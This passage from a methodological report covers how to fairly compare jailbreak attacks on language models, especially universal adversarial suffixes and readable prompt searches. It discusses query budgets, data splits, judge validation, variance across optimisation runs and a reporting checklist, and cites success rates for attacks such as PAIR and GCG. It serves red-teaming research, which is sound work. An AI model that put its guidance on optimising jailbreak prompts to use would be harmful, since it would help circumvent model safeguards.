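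The argument for equal budgets is that published settings are often just as arbitrary, and a generous setting can raise the success rate by itself. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and also plot success against the average number of tokens per request. PAIR did well but used many more tokens than ReNeLLM, which had competitive success rates.

Published settings can also be used to check that a reimplementation works. Across the 30 attacks, the rates Fang's group obtained averaged only 0.26 points above the published ones, but errors in both directions offset each other in that average. The agents also reworked an attack only if it fell more than 10 points short, and kept the new version only if it did at least as well, which pushed the average up. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and the largest were 16 points too low and 20 too high, so a difference of about 5 points between two reimplemented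 attacks could come from the code.

A baseline written from the paper alone can be much weaker than the real attack. For five selected attacks, giving the agents writing the baselines the official code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%, and one attack gained 48.6 percentage points. The details missing from the papers were mostly defaults, formats and retry rules.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compromises by giving each family of attacks its own query budget: 15 for transferred white-box attacks, 80 for attacks that use an attacker model, and 5 or 36 for templates, depending on the kind. This is reasonable for comparisons within a family, but it leaves the original problem in place for comparisons between families. The paper also tests GCG using five ready-made suffixes, two of them downloaded from the original GCG repository, so the test measures how well old suffixes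 transfer.

Running both kinds of test seems better than choosing between them. The evaluator first reproduces each attack at its published settings, then measures its success over a range of shared budgets, retuning it for each one. Without retuning, an equal budget can be unfair to a method designed for a larger one. Neither Fang and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested white-box attacks, so their studies don't settle how the two families in this report compare.

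### A worked design

Suppose an evaluator gives GCG and an evolutionary search for readable text the same resources, restricts the attacker to writing the user's message, and compares the strength of the universal prompts they find. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison can show which one finds the stronger prompt but not why.

Both methods get the weights of the same source models. The readable search doesn't need gradients, but it may use token probabilities. Both place their text after the request, with the same system prompt and a limit of, say, 100 tokens. A shared limit is fairer than a fixed length, like the one in LARGO's comparison with GCG, because a method may work best with a short text.

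Each method runs from two starting points, a neutral placeholder and one hand-written template. The placeholder runs show what the search can do by itself, and the template runs show whether the search can improve on human work. Reporting only the better result for each method would hide this difference.

The evaluator removes near-duplicate requests before dividing the rest. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request version of AdvBench because the full set contains duplicates and near-duplicates, and a duplicate in both the training and test sets would make memorising look like generalising. A possible division is:

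| Requests | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 25 per run, drawn from a pool of 200 | Guide the search |
| Selection | 100 | Choose settings, and choose which text to keep from each run |
| Test | 200 | Measure the final result once |

Each run gets a new draw of 25 training requests, and both methods use the same draws. Huang and colleagues found that some requests produce much better suffixes than others, so using one fixed set for every run would hide how much the results depend on which requests were drawn.

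The comparison uses three models as sources and holds back at least two others until the final test. The results are arranged in a grid of source and target models to separate direct attacks from transfer. Several targets are necessary because rankings can reverse between them. In the results from Fang's group, attacks that learn from the target's replies averaged 71.5% on GPT-4, compared with 45.0% for attacks that sample many prompts at random. On GPT-5.1, attacks that learn from replies averaged 26.8%, and random sampling averaged 50.9%.

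During each search, the evaluator saves the best text after 1%, 10% and 100% of the computation, and later tests all three to plot success against computation. The evaluator should list target calls and attacker-model calls separately, and include the computation used for tuning and failed runs in the total.

Every final text gets the same number of replies per request, with the same decoding settings. The unchanged request and the unedited template also get that number. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that replies generated without randomness can serve as an extra control, but these replies shouldn't be the only test if real users receive sampled ones.

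The final judge should be a different model from any used in the search. Sharing a model doesn't always inflate the result, but it makes the result harder to trust. In Nguyen's results, a persuasion-based attack with prompts written by Qwen3-30B ranked first, at 52.7%, when Qwen3-30B was also the judge, but scored only 6.7% with a trained classifier. PAIR used Qwen3-30B as its judge during the search, yet scored lower with that judge than with the classifier.

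People then check the judge by labelling, for example, 100 accepted and 100 rejected replies for each method and target. They see only the original request and the reply. If 80 of the accepted replies are harmful, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so a much smaller sample would be of little use for comparing methods.

A fair comparison needs human checks of the automatic judge on the baselines as well as the new method. Two people labelled 200 replies to ECHO without seeing any automatic scores, and agreed with each other on 95% of them. Their labels gave success rates within 2 points of the automatic judge's. This is good evidence that ECHO's rate is accurate, but Wu and colleagues report no such check for the baselines.

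Judge errors can differ between methods partly because of style. Nguyen's group found that three models changed their ratings of an answer's quality when only its emotional tone had changed. That test covered general quality, but a readable prompt that asks for a story could similarly affect a harmfulness judge. Changing only the format of some replies and judging them again would help detect this.

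### Why each optimisation run counts once

A universal search produces one text, which the evaluator tests on many requests. The results show how well that text works. They are much weaker evidence about the method, because another run with a different random seed might have found a far better or worse text. Testing on more requests would measure that one text more accurately but would not show how much the texts vary between runs.

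If an evaluator makes $R$ runs and tests every resulting text on the same $n$ requests, the variance of the method's average success rate is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{Rn}.$$

Here $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between runs, $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance between requests, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the remaining variance, including randomness in the replies. Adding requests shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

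Meade and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 20 points between GCG suffixes. If that is typical, the standard error from a single run is at least 20 points, even with a million test requests. Averaging ten runs reduces the error from variation between suffixes to 6.3 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, a comparison of two methods needs about 16 runs of each if the true difference is 20 points, and about 63 of each if it is 10 points. The spread may be smaller for readable prompts, and a few trial runs would give a first estimate.

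If a universal search on an 8-billion-parameter model takes seven hours, as estimated earlier, 16 runs take about 110 hours for each combination of method, source model and starting text. An evaluator without that much compute time could drop a starting text or a source model rather than reduce the number of runs, because with only one run per combination, chance could explain any difference between combinations.

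Many studies use three runs per method. A simple test for so few runs computes each run's average success rate, then checks how often randomly reassigning the runs to the two methods would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per method, there are only 20 possible assignments, so the two-sided p-value is 2 in 20, or 0.10, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With four runs per method, it can fall to 2 in 70, or about 0.03.

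Per-request attacks run a separate search for every request. Resampling requests, as He and colleagues do to estimate uncertainty, therefore also captures much of the random variation in the searches. A universal prompt comes from one search shared across requests, so the same calculation would leave out the variation between runs entirely.

The right unit of replication also depends on what the attacker would do. If an attacker makes ten runs and keeps the best text, the method includes all ten runs and the selection, so the best text from one batch of ten is a single observation of that method.

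### Comparing two finished prompts

Sometimes the question really is about two particular texts, such as two published prompts that a provider wants to rank. A paired test is suitable here because both prompts face the same requests. Suppose prompt A comes from a suffix search and prompt B from a readable-prompt search, and the results on 200 test requests are:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
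| **A succeeds** | 60 | 40 |
| **A fails** | 20 | 80 |

A succeeds on 50% of the requests and B on 40%. The 140 requests on which they had the same result don't show which is better. If the prompts were equally good, the other 60 should split roughly evenly, like coin flips. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20}=\frac{400}{60}\approx 6.67.$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.01, and an exact coin-flip calculation gives 0.013. The estimated difference is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 to 17.5. Treating the results as two unrelated groups of 200 would give a larger p-value, about 0.04, because it ignores that some requests are easier than others for both prompts.

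There is good evidence that A works better than B on requests like these, provided that the judge is equally accurate for both, but very little that suffix search works better than readable-prompt search. If success rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points between runs, two texts from the same method would differ by 10 points or more about 72% of the time. McNemar's test would often find a significant difference between two such texts, and the difference would be real even though the same method produced both.

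The test also assumes one result per request. If each of 200 prompts gets ten replies, the results are not 2,000 independent pairs. The evaluator could compare the two methods' success rates within each request, or combine the replies to each prompt into one result, using the same rule throughout.

### A reporting checklist

Missing details are hard to reconstruct later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the records from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to analyse again. A report that compares universal prompts should give:

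- the question, and what the attacker can see, write and spend
- the source and target models, with versions, dates, system prompts, chat formats and decoding settings
- any separate filters on inputs or replies
- where the requests came from, how the evaluators removed duplicates, and which requests they used for training, selection and testing
- the origin of every seed text, the hours spent on it and its success rate before optimisation
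- the position and maximum length of the optimised text, and any limit on how unnatural it may be
- whether each baseline uses official code, and how closely it reproduces the published result
- the settings tried for each method, the cost of the tuning and the results for all of them
- success at several budgets, with separate figures for finding a prompt and using it
- the number of optimisation runs, the result of every run and the rule for choosing a final text
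- the number of prompts and replies allowed per request, and how they combine into one success or failure
- the success criterion, the judges used in the search and in the final test, and the error rates from hand-labelled replies for each method and target
- the success rate of the unchanged request with the same number of replies
- the difference between methods with a confidence interval, and whether that interval reflects variation between runs, requests or both
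- whether other researchers can get the individual verdicts and replies, with controlled access to anything harmful
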